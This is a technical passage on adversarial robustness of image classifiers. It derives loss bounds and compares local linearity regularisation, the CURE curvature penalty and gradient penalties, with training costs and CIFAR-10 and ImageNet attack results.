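$$\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\,\delta \le \gamma(\varepsilon,x) + |\rho(\delta)|,$$

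so a small linearity error means a small Gauss-Newton curvature, as long as $\rho$ is small too.

The remaining step is to show that small curvature implies a small slope. Let $\Delta z = J\delta$ be the change that the perturbation makes in the linearised logits, and let $\overline{\Delta z} = \sum_i p_i \Delta z_i$ be its average over the classes, weighted by their probabilities. Then

$$\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x) = \overline{\Delta z} - \Delta z_y, \qquad \delta^\top G\,\delta = \sum_i p_i\left(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z}\right)^2.$$

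The slope is the distance of the correct class from the average, and the curvature is the variance across classes. One term of the variance, the one for the correct class, equals $p_y(\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x))^2$. No other term is negative, so $p_y(\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x))^2 \le \delta^\top G\,\delta$. Combining this with the previous inequality gives Proposition C.2:

$$|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p_y}\left(\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + |\rho(\delta)|\right)}.$$

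Qin and colleagues reach the same result by factoring the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Their Proposition C.1 is the counterpart for squared error:

$$|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)| \le 2\sqrt{2\,\ell(x)\left(\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+|\rho(\delta)|\right)}.$$

The bound holds without its inner factor of 2. In the paper's proof, the squared slope is at most $\|J\delta\|^2$ times the squared residual. The first factor is at most $2(\gamma+|\rho|)$ and the second equals $2\ell(x)$, so the squared slope is at most $4\ell(x)(\gamma+|\rho|)$, where the paper has 8 instead of 4.

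Both propositions rely on these losses curving when the outputs change. If the loss hardly curves, the outputs can hardly have changed, so the slope must also be small. The argument is incomplete because the paper does not bound $\rho(\delta)$. Qin and colleagues say only that the slope shrinks with $\gamma$ if $\rho$ is negligible.

The remainder $\rho$ can be large even when the logits are exactly linear. Suppose there are two classes, the correct class's logit is 5 higher than the other's, and the worst perturbation reduces this difference by 10. The loss then rises from 0.007 to 5.007. The gradient term accounts for 0.07 of the rise and the Gauss-Newton term for 0.33, which leaves $\rho = 4.60$. In a real network, changes in $J$ across the ball add more error. The two propositions make it plausible, but do not guarantee, that penalising $\gamma$ is enough.

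A simpler argument, which is original here and comes from none of the papers cited, needs no quadratic model. It relies only on the fact that cross-entropy cannot be negative. Take the perturbation opposite to FGSM, $\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))$. The linear approximation falls by $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1$ there, and the true loss exceeds that approximation by at most $\gamma$. Hence

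$$0 \le \ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) - \varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1 + \gamma(\varepsilon,x),$$

which gives $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1 \le \ell(x) + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$. Substituting this into the bound on the worst-case loss yields

$$\max_{\delta\in B(\varepsilon)}\ell(x+\delta) \le 2\ell(x) + 2\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

Because the loss is never negative, a loss that is low at $x$ must either be shallow or bend within the ball. If it were steep and straight, it would fall below zero in the downhill direction before reaching the edge of the ball. The factor of 2 on the clean loss is the best possible in general, because a perfectly linear loss that drops almost to zero on one side of the ball rises to almost $2\ell(x)$ on the other.

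In the earlier example, this bound gives 0.50, compared with 0.44 when the gradient is known. Any correctly classified input with $\ell(x)+\gamma$ below $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2 \approx 0.347$ keeps its prediction throughout the ball, whatever its gradient. In the same example, Proposition C.2 limits the slope term to 0.35 even if $\rho$ is zero, while the elementary argument limits it to 0.25. The proposition gives the smaller limit only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.02 and $\rho$ is negligible.

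The bound also implies that $\ell(x)+\gamma$ is at least 0.347 wherever an attack succeeds. The network that Qin and colleagues trained with eight PGD steps classified 87.20% of test images correctly without an attack and 46.03% under attack. For at least 41% of the test images, then, the attack turned a correct classification into an error, and $\ell(x)+\gamma$ must be at least 0.347. The network's linearity error on the training images was only of the order of 0.1. That figure is therefore a poor guide to individual test images, many of which must have a much higher clean loss or a much higher linearity error.

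The elementary argument needs the full symmetric ball, because it uses the step opposite to the attack. Attacks on images usually also keep every pixel value between 0 and 255, which can rule that step out. A black pixel can only become brighter, so if the loss rises with its brightness, the opposite step would need a pixel value below zero. If $\gamma$ is measured only over valid images, the loss could then be low, perfectly linear and arbitrarily steep. Qin and colleagues define $\gamma$ over the whole ball, including impossible pixel values, which restores the argument because the loss is still non-negative there. The difference matters most on MNIST, whose images Goodfellow and colleagues describe as essentially binary, so nearly every pixel is at one end of its range. Proposition 4.1 itself holds for any set of perturbations, clipped or not.

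In practice, Qin and colleagues obtained better results when they kept a separate gradient term, especially on ImageNet.

### A linear score can have a non-linear loss

The 2014 hypothesis that networks are "too linear" is still in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls the first-order calculation the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents. Distinguishing slope from curvature resolves part of the hypothesis's apparent conflict with local linearisation. The rest is resolved because the hypothesis and the defence concern the linearity of different functions.

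Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is about the score, which small changes to many inputs can move a long way. Local linearisation acts on the loss, which is a curved function of the score. In logistic regression with weights $w$, bias $b$ and labels $y = \pm 1$, the exact worst-case loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)}\right).$$

The two-class example above is a case of this formula, with a lead of 5 and $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 10$. The score is linear, but the linearity error of the loss is 4.93. The model is so confident at the clean input that the loss is almost flat there, so a linear estimate from the gradient misses most of the rise.

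A model that is "too linear" in the 2014 sense can therefore have a highly non-linear loss. The bound $2\ell(x)+2\gamma$ excludes such a model when the clean loss and the linearity error are both small, because a linear score steep enough to flip the prediction would make the loss curve too much. The two claims are compatible because a low loss that stays nearly linear across the ball prevents the steep linear scores that cause vulnerability.

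Whether a small linearity error limits the worst-case loss depends on the choice of loss. A margin loss computed from the logits has no lower limit, and for a two-class linear score its linearity error is zero however steep the score is. Penalising $\gamma$ alone would then give no protection. Qin and colleagues note that their bounds on the slope do not extend to general losses.

### Curvature and the smallest fooling perturbation

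Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. They fix the rise in loss that an attacker needs and bound the Euclidean length of the smallest perturbation, $r^*$, that achieves it. Their theorem covers two classes and assumes that the loss near $x$ is exactly quadratic, with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$. Let $c = \log 2 - \ell(x)$ be the required rise, $\nu \ge 0$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$, and $u$ the corresponding unit eigenvector. Then

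$$\frac{2c}{\|g\|+\sqrt{\|g\|^2+2\nu c}} \;\le\; \|r^*\| \;\le\; \frac{2c}{|g^\top u|+\sqrt{(g^\top u)^2+2\nu c}}.$$

A perturbation of length $\alpha$ raises the quadratic by at most $\|g\|\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$. It cannot fool the classifier unless this amount is at least $c$, so setting the two equal and solving for $\alpha$ gives the lower bound. Moving a distance $\alpha$ along $u$ or $-u$, whichever increases the loss more, raises the quadratic by $|g^\top u|\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$. Setting this equal to $c$ gives the length of a perturbation that succeeds, which is an upper bound on the length of the smallest successful one.

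With $\|g\| = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the lower bound depends on the curvature as follows.

| Largest eigenvalue $\nu$ | Lower bound on $\|r^*\|$ |
|---|---|
| tends to 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.23 |

Higher curvature thus more than halves the guaranteed distance, even though the slope is the same. Reducing the slope to zero would not make the input safe, because at $\nu = 10$ a perturbation of length $\sqrt{2c/\nu} \approx 0.32$ would still fool the model.

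The upper and lower bounds coincide when the gradient points along $u$. After adversarial fine-tuning, the average cosine between the gradient and $u$ was 0.90. For $\nu = 1$, this gives an upper bound of 0.45, close to the lower bound of 0.41. The cosine of 0.43 before fine-tuning would give an upper bound of 0.66. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simpler but much weaker lower bound, $c/\|g\| - 2\nu c^2/\|g\|^3$, which in this example is already zero at $\nu = 1$.

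*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* gives a related bound using the relative curvature $C$, which is the curvature divided by the gradient length. To second order, a perturbation of length $s$ changes the output by at most about $s\|\nabla f\|(1 + sC)$. Even with no curvature, the output can still change by $s\|\nabla f\|$, which fits the paper's finding that low relative curvature alone gave very little protection.

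Euclidean bounds become much weaker when converted to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On CIFAR-10, a corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is at a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon \approx 55\varepsilon$ from the centre. A guaranteed Euclidean distance of 0.50 therefore guarantees only about 2.3/255 per pixel. For the same reason, if no eigenvalue exceeds $\nu$ in absolute value, the quadratic model gives $\gamma \le \tfrac{1}{2}\nu \times 3072\,\varepsilon^2$, or about $1.5\nu$ at 8/255. Guaranteeing a linearity error of 0.05 would then require eigenvalues below 0.033. Few networks are likely to need a limit this strict, because it covers the worst case, in which the direction of sharpest curvature points straight at a corner.

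The theorem also describes the quadratic, which may differ from the real loss. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a version without this assumption. They work with the margin $f$, the correct logit minus the wrong one, and let $K_R$ be the largest norm of its Hessian anywhere within distance $R$ of the input. Let $s$ be the size of the gradient of $f$ at $x$ in the dual norm. Then, for every choice of $R$, the size of any fooling perturbation is at least

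$$\min\left(R,\; \frac{2f(x)}{2s + R\,K_R}\right),$$

and the best guarantee comes from the $R$ that makes this largest. If $K_R$ is the same for every $R$, the best $R$ solves $sR + \tfrac{1}{2}K_R R^2 = f(x)$. This is the equation behind the earlier lower bound, with the margin in place of the required rise in loss, so a gradient norm of 1, a margin of 0.5 and a curvature of 10 again give 0.23. But the curvature is now a maximum over a whole region, which is far harder to compute than a value at one point. For training, Mustafa and colleagues replace it with the value at $x$, and so return to assuming that the margin is close to quadratic.

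The quadratic model can also help to choose an attack's step size. When the loss bends downwards along the FGSM direction, its peak may lie inside the ball, in which case a full step overshoots it. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) estimates where the peak is from two gradients that single-step adversarial training already computes, one before the attack step and one after. If the slope along the attack direction has halved after a step of size $\alpha_0$, a quadratic loss peaks at $2\alpha_0$. If the slope has not fallen, there is no peak ahead and the method allows the largest step.

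### What a trivial bound can contribute

A NeurIPS reviewer of Qin and colleagues' paper called the analysis in Proposition 4.1 trivial. That is fair mathematically, because the inequality follows from defining the linearity error as whatever the linear approximation misses. It holds for any loss with a gradient at $x$, however irregular the loss is elsewhere. The proposition does not show that $\gamma$ is small or that training can reduce it. It is useful because it splits the worst-case loss into a part that can be computed exactly from one gradient and a part that can mislead gradient attacks. A training method can then target the second part directly.

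If the attack used in training found the true maximum, minimising an upper bound on the rise in loss should work no better than minimising the rise itself, as adversarial training does. But the loss surface can bend in a way that makes a short attack miss the maximum. That bend increases the linearity error, which measures deviations in both directions. This is probably part of why two steps were enough for Qin and colleagues' linearity penalty but not for adversarial training. Their penalty still needs a reasonable search for the largest deviation, since with one step it gave only 1.6% accuracy under attack.

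The remaining reviewer objected that Qin and colleagues penalise the slope only along the perturbation with the largest linearity error, whereas the bound on the worst-case loss is small only if the slope is small in every direction. The objection is correct, because that perturbation may be almost perpendicular to the gradient, and the penalty would then be close to zero even where the loss is steep. But the omission is less serious because training also minimises the clean loss $\ell(x)$ and the linearity error $\gamma$, which together limit the slope in every direction through the inequality $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1 \le \ell(x)+\gamma$.

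## How is a network trained to have a locally linear loss?

The local linearity regulariser (LLR) turns the bound on the worst-case loss into a training objective. For each training image, Qin and colleagues minimise

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \mu\,\big|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big|,$$

where $\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$ is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is furthest from the true loss, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the weights of the two penalties. CURE, the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, does not search for such a perturbation. It compares the gradient at two points instead. With either method the weight update has to differentiate a gradient, which ordinary training never does.

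### One LLR update

An LLR update has four steps:

1. Compute the loss $\ell(x)$ and the gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ for a batch of clean images.
2. Draw a starting perturbation $\delta$ uniformly at random from the ball.
3. Take a few gradient steps that increase $g(\delta;x)$, the gap between the true loss and its linear approximation, and project back into the ball after each.
4. Hold $\delta$ fixed and change the weights to reduce $\ell(x) + \lambda g(\delta;x) + \mu|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)|$.

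The third step looks like PGD but climbs a different function. Let $e = \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)$ be the error of the linear approximation with its sign. Then

$$\nabla_\delta\, g(\delta;x) = \mathrm{sign}(e)\,\big(\nabla\ell(x+\delta) - \nabla\ell(x)\big).$$

This attack follows the difference between the gradient at the perturbed image and the gradient at the clean image, whereas an ordinary attack follows only the first. The clean gradient does not depend on $\delta$, so it is computed once and each step then takes the same computation as a step of PGD. The attack must start from a random $\delta$, because at $\delta = 0$ the two gradients are equal and their difference is zero.

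The search for a large violation of linearity may well end at a perturbation that lowers the loss. If the loss is exactly quadratic with Hessian $H$, then $\delta$ and $-\delta$ both violate linearity by $\tfrac{1}{2}|\delta^\top H\delta|$, even when one raises the loss and the other lowers it. A perturbation that lowers the loss would be useless for adversarial training, but it measures non-linearity just as well as one that raises it.

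For the inner steps, Qin and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate by the recent size of its gradient, with a step size of 0.1. Adam's first step moves every coordinate by about the full step size. If 0.1 is in the same units as the radius, 8/255 ≈ 0.031, the first step carries practically every pixel to the edge of the ball, and later steps can only move pixels back or across to the other edge. (Their printed algorithm subtracts the step, which would reduce $g$ if taken literally. The sign has to be plus.)

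Holding $\delta$ fixed in the last step is sound for the linearity penalty if $\delta$ maximises $g$. By Danskin's theorem, the update can then ignore how the maximiser shifts as the weights change. The theorem does not cover the gradient term, because $\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$ does not maximise that term, so the update leaves out part of its true derivative.

### Differentiating through a gradient

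In adversarial training, the input gradient serves only to choose a perturbation. In LLR it is also part of the objective, and it changes whenever the weights $\theta$ change, so the update needs

$$\nabla_\theta\big(\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell\big) = \frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\,\delta .$$

The matrix of mixed derivatives has a row for every weight and a column for every pixel, so it is far too large to write out. Software computes the product directly by recording the operations of the first backward pass and backpropagating through them. Finlay and Oberman trace this technique, called double backpropagation, to 1991 work by Drucker and LeCun, who used it to improve accuracy on new data.

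The extra computation is considerable. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, estimate that an epoch of training with such a penalty takes three times as much computation as an epoch of FGSM training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* counts two passes through the network per batch for ordinary training, five for a penalty on the gradient, and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. The measured times were in almost the same proportions.

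Counted this way, LLR with $M$ inner steps takes roughly $2M + 7$ passes: five for the clean image and its differentiated gradient, two for each inner step, and two for the loss at the perturbed image. Adversarial training with $k$ steps takes $2k + 2$. LLR takes more passes for the same number of steps, so it is faster only because it needs fewer steps. On ImageNet, where LLR uses 2 steps and adversarial training uses 30, the estimate is 11 passes against 62, which agrees well with the fivefold speed-up that Qin and colleagues report.

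It does not agree with what they told the NeurIPS reviewers. They said that LLR takes only twice as much computation as ordinary ImageNet training and that adversarial training takes 30 times as much, which would make LLR 15 times as fast as adversarial training. The figure of 30 fits the count, but the figure of two seems to include only the inner steps.

Finite differences can avoid double backpropagation. Finlay and Oberman take the unit vector $d$ along the gradient and approximate

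$$\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

Once $d$ is fixed, the right-hand side contains only loss values, so one ordinary backward pass is enough. Their ImageNet networks took 50% longer to train than standard ones. The approximation is poor where the loss bends within a distance $h$, but upward bending increases the penalty, which is useful here. ELLE, proposed by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, also penalises a combination of loss values rather than gradients.

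### The settings that matter

Qin and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and $\mu$ by a parameter sweep. They also weighted the clean loss, so the trade-off depends only on the ratios between the three weights.

| Setting | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the clean loss | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| $\lambda$ (linearity error) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| $\mu$ (gradient term) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
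| Inner steps | 10 or 15 | 2 | 10 |
| Epochs of training | 110 | 100 | 55 |
| Epochs over which $\varepsilon$ grows | 15 | 20 | 90 |

The network used softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, instead of ReLU because the penalty requires a smooth loss. Softplus is a smooth curve of nearly the same shape. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, and its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Double backpropagation through a ReLU network therefore treats the pattern of active and inactive units as fixed, although the gradient may change mainly through changes in that pattern.

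*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* shows how much the choice of activation function can matter. A ResNet-50 trained with a gradient penalty reached 16.94% clean accuracy and 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack with ReLU, compared with 60.34% and 30.00% with GELU. Under adversarial training, switching from ReLU to GELU raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 31.60% to 32.64%. The gradient penalty applied to the size of the gradient, not the linearity error, so the effect on LLR could be smaller. Gradient penalties can also work with ReLU, which Finlay and Oberman used in their CIFAR-10 networks.

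Batch normalisation rescales each unit using its mean and variance over the current batch. Qin and colleagues compute these statistics on the clean images and use them for every term. If the network recomputed them on the perturbed images, $\ell(x+\delta)$ and $\ell(x)$ would come from slightly different functions, and $g$ would include the difference between those functions.

Training starts with a radius of $\varepsilon = 0$ and slowly increases it. For a quadratic loss the linearity error grows with $\varepsilon^2$, so the penalty is tiny at first and the network can learn to classify before it has to be linear over the full ball. The printed settings for 16/255 cannot be right, because the radius grows over 90 epochs but training stops after 55. If the growth is linear, the network would never train at a radius above about 10/255. This may be a misprint, but it is worth checking before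 repeating the experiment.

On CIFAR-10, the 28-layer network used 10 inner steps and the 40-layer network used 15. In their NeurIPS reply, Qin and colleagues explain that they tuned CIFAR-10 for robustness rather than speed, and that two steps would also have worked. Without the gradient term, two steps gave the 28-layer network 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 49.38% for the longer search. Clean accuracy also differed, at 90.46% and 84.75% respectively, so the two runs may have differed in more than the number of steps.

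### With and without the gradient term

A small linearity error already limits the slope when the clean loss is low, so Qin and colleagues trained with $\mu = 0$ to test whether the gradient term is redundant. The attack column below gives accuracy under the strongest attack they report for each dataset, which was untargeted on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
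|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Linearity error only | 84.75% | 49.38% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Both terms | 86.83% | 51.13% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Linearity error only | 71.40% | 41.30% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Both terms | 72.70% | 47.00% |

The linearity penalty accounts for most of LLR's robustness on CIFAR-10, where the gradient term adds 1.75 points. On ImageNet the gradient term adds 5.7 points, and without it LLR would be only 1.6 points ahead of the adversarially trained network. The ImageNet test used 1,000 images, so that lead would be 16 images and could easily be chance. The tuned weights fit this pattern, since the gradient term's weight $\mu$ is smaller than the linearity penalty's weight $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10 but twice as large as $\lambda$ on ImageNet.

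Clean accuracy also rose with the gradient term on both datasets, which suggests that the term does not simply improve robustness by reducing accuracy.

### Two objections to the objective

A reviewer of Qin and colleagues' paper objected that the gradient term measures the slope only along $\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$, and suggested instead penalising $\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2$, the Euclidean length of the gradient.

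In their reply at NeurIPS, Qin and colleagues accept the mathematics and report that they had tried this penalty. A small weight gave about 49.4% accuracy under attack, no better than using the linearity error alone, and a large weight reduced clean accuracy to 80%. They suggest that the penalty is a looser bound than their own term and restricts the loss in every direction.

This only partly resolves the objection. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the exact slope term is $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1$. The gradient's Euclidean length is a loose substitute for this term, so a fair test would combine the linearity error with the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm.

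A better defence of the objective, which the paper does not give, starts from the bound $2\ell(x) + 2\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$ on the worst-case loss, which has no gradient term. With the paper's CIFAR-10 weights, the objective is $2\ell + 4\gamma + 3|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}^\top\nabla\ell|$, which is never smaller than this bound, and the same is true with its ImageNet weights. The objective is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whatever perturbation the gradient term uses, provided that $\gamma$ is the true maximum. In training, $\gamma$ is only an estimate from 2 to 15 steps.

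The bound then holds even without the gradient term, and whether adding the term helps is an empirical question. One reason it might help is that the gradient of a robust network can lie close to the direction of greatest curvature, as it did after adversarial fine-tuning. Where it does, the perturbation that most violates linearity should lie roughly along the gradient, so the term measures nearly the full slope.

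Another reviewer asked why minimising an upper bound should work better than minimising the attacked loss. In the same NeurIPS reply, Qin and colleagues argue that it saves computation, because a strong enough attack on ImageNet takes about 30 steps unless the loss is nearly linear. This is a good argument for LLR with two steps, but a weaker one for the CIFAR-10 networks, which used 10 or 15 steps, since four were already enough for adversarial training to avoid collapse there. Any advantage of LLR with 10 or 15 steps needs another explanation, perhaps that its penalty also discourages downward bends, which adversarial training ignores.

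### From the Hessian to the CURE penalty

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ of the input Hessian $H$. (These are unrelated to the weight $\lambda$ in LLR.) They want all of them to be small, whether positive or negative, so they penalise the sum of their squares. This is the squared Frobenius norm, which is also the sum of the squares of all entries of the matrix:

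$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \mathrm{trace}(H^2) = \|H\|_F^2 .$$

Computing it directly would require the whole Hessian. But if $z$ is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $zz^\top$ is the identity matrix, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hz\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[z^\top H^2 z\big] = \mathrm{trace}(H^2).$$

The penalty now needs only products of the Hessian with vectors, and a difference of two gradients approximates each product:

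$$\|H\|_F^2 \approx \frac{1}{h^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2 .$$

Averaging over many random directions would still be slow, because each takes another backward pass. It would also be wasteful. Only a few eigenvalues are large, and a random direction of unit length has on average only 1/3,072 of its squared length along any one eigenvector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore replace the average with a single direction in which they expect high curvature, and absorb the factor $1/h^2$ into the weight of the penalty:

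$$L_r = \big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))\|_2}.$$

The direction is the FGSM perturbation, scaled to unit length. It was chosen because earlier work had found high curvature along the gradient, and the sign of the gradient was used because the defence was against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Using the gradient itself gave almost identical results.

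CURE uses the same kind of perturbed point as FGSM training, but it penalises the difference between the gradient there and the gradient at the clean image. Bending the loss surface can reduce the FGSM training loss, but it therefore increases the CURE penalty.

The step $h$ sets the distance over which the gradient should stay constant. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tune for 20 epochs, increasing $h$ from 0 to 1.5 over the first 5 and then keeping it there. They use a penalty weight of 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for the wider network. The units of $h$ are unclear. They give pixel values as running from 0 to 255, and on that scale a step of Euclidean length 1.5 changes each of the 3,072 inputs by only 0.027, about 300 times less than an attack at 8/255. If $h$ is instead measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the same step changes each input by 6.9/255. The second reading is more plausible, because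 they chose a finite step to measure the loss on the scale of an attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also write the CURE penalty with the full FGSM perturbation as the step.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes to compute CURE, compared with around 10 for a strong attack. Their count omits the computation needed to differentiate both gradients with respect to the weights. CURE still takes less computation than adversarial training, but the saving is less than the roughly fivefold difference in these counts.

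### What each penalty can miss

CURE compares the loss gradient at only two points, $x$ and $x + hz$, along one direction. The penalty can therefore be zero even if the loss bends sharply in another direction, or if the gradient changes between the two points and then returns to its old value. In practice, the restriction to one direction did less harm than it might have. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the Frobenius norm of the Hessian from 100 random directions during fine-tuning, and it fell along with the penalty.

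Mustafa and colleagues replace the fixed direction with a search for the direction of highest curvature. They run a separate search for the margin between the correct class and each wrong class, using 10 steps of gradient ascent. With ten classes, each update needs 90 Hessian-vector products per image, and each product takes about as much computation as a backward pass. They tested the method only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small greyscale images, where it gave more robustness than a gradient penalty at the larger radii. Because they use the exact Hessian at $x$ instead of CURE's finite step, they lose information about how the gradient changes further away.

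In principle, LLR covers every direction and distance in the ball, but in practice it covers only the points its search reaches. Like PGD, the search can miss a narrow ridge in an otherwise flat loss, because $\nabla\ell(x+\delta)$ and $\nabla\ell(x)$ are both zero on the flat part, leaving the search no gradient to follow. Training repeats the search from a new starting point each time the image comes up, but every search could still miss a ridge that fills a tiny part of a 3,072-dimensional ball.

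The two methods also measure curvature differently. For a quadratic loss, LLR penalises $\tfrac{1}{2}|\delta^\top H\delta|$, which can be zero even when the gradient changes a lot between $x$ and $x+\delta$. CURE penalises $\|H\delta\|^2$ with $\delta = hz$, which is zero only if the gradient does not change. CURE therefore gets more information from one perturbation than LLR does, which may be why it does not need a search.

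CURE does not penalise slope directly, so its regulariser is zero for any perfectly linear loss, however steep. Only the clean loss in the objective discourages a steep slope.

### Penalising the gradient alone

The opposite choice is to penalise the slope and leave the curvature alone. Finlay and Oberman derive a penalty of this kind from a modified attack. Suppose an attacker can make a perturbation of any size $t$ but pays $t^2/(2a)$ for it, where $a$ is a constant. If the gradient has norm $s$ and the curvature is at most $C$, the loss rises by at most $st + \tfrac{1}{2}Ct^2$. The attacker's best net gain is then at most

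$$\frac{a}{2(1-aC)}\,s^2,$$

as long as $aC$ is below 1. Adding a multiple of the squared gradient norm to the clean loss therefore bounds this kind of attack. The curvature is hidden in the multiplier, which grows without limit as $aC$ approaches 1, so the derivation assumes the near-linearity that LLR and CURE try to produce.

Earlier gradient penalties had not been competitive with multi-step adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* attributes this mainly to ReLU, and partly to optimisation, because the size of the gradient changes drastically early in training. Its penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient needed an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate. With these and a transformer that uses smooth activations, it came within about five points of adversarial training's robust accuracy on ImageNet, for perturbations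 of size 4/255. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 narrowed the gap by less than a point and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

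## How well do networks trained this way withstand strong attacks?

In independent tests on CIFAR-10, LLR was about as robust as reported, while CURE's accuracy under attack was about three percentage points lower than reported. The best LLR network is 52.8% accurate against perturbations of up to 8/255, about the same as the best 2019 methods that trained on the same images. The best networks listed in 2026 reach 73.7%, mainly because they are larger and also train on generated images.

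### Attacking every wrong class

Qin and colleagues tuned their attacks to push accuracy as low as they could. Each run takes 200 steps with the Adam optimiser, which they consistently found stronger than stepping along the sign of the gradient. They repeat it from 20 random starting points, and a single success counts against the network. Three versions differ in the wrong class they pursue:

- The untargeted attack raises whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and may switch class along the way.
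- The random-targeted attack picks one wrong class at random and keeps to it. Its result is a success rate, the share of images that end up in the chosen class.
- The multi-targeted attack tries every wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-10 that means 9 classes, 20 starts and 200 steps, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image.

The multi-targeted attack gave the lowest accuracy throughout. A small example shows how an untargeted attack can miss a perturbation that a targeted one finds. Suppose the attacker can move the input only along one line, by an amount $u$ between −1 and 1. The correct class leads class A by $1 - 0.9u$ and class B by $2 + 2.2u$. A is the closer rival at the clean input, so an untargeted attack moves towards $u = 1$, where the correct class still leads by 0.1. An attack aimed at B moves to $u = -1$, where B leads the correct class by 0.2. A random restart might start close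 enough to $u = -1$ to find B by luck, but this is much less likely in 3,072 dimensions, because random noise hardly changes the logits.

The loss in this example is nonlinear even though all the logits are linear. With only these three classes, the cross-entropy at $u = -1$ is 0.48 above its linear approximation. A network whose linearity error is below 0.48 therefore cannot behave as in this example, which is a reason to expect LLR networks to lose less accuracy than others when the attack tries every class.

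All three attacks maximise a difference between two logits instead of the cross-entropy. A reviewer of Qin and colleagues' paper found it unconvincing that this should make a stronger attack, and the paper offers only the observation that it does. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, supply a reason. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

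$$\nabla \ell(x) = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla f_y(x) + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla f_i(x),$$

and every coefficient in it goes to zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. On a very confident network, rounding turns most of the gradient into exact zeros and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein show this on a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy. Their cross-entropy attack left 79.67%, while an attack on a ratio of logit differences left 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, was enough to make the cross-entropy attack far more effective.

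### CIFAR-10: ahead of its baselines, level with a published rival

Qin and colleagues trained their own versions of the competing methods, with the same architecture and softplus activation as LLR. One of these, TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises the difference between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images. The weight on this penalty sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. The results below are for a 40-layer wide residual network (Wide-ResNet-40-8) at 8/255, tested on all 10,000 test images. The 20-step attack follows the sign of the gradient, as PGD does.

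| Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| Adversarial training, ReLU | 85.58% | 56.32% | 52.34% | 46.89% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |

The ranking depends on the attack. Adversarial training with softplus is slightly ahead of LLR under the two weaker attacks and three points behind under the strongest. Activation matters about as much as the choice between these two methods, since replacing ReLU with softplus added 2.9 points to adversarial training. (It did nothing for TRADES, whose ReLU version scored 50.84%.)

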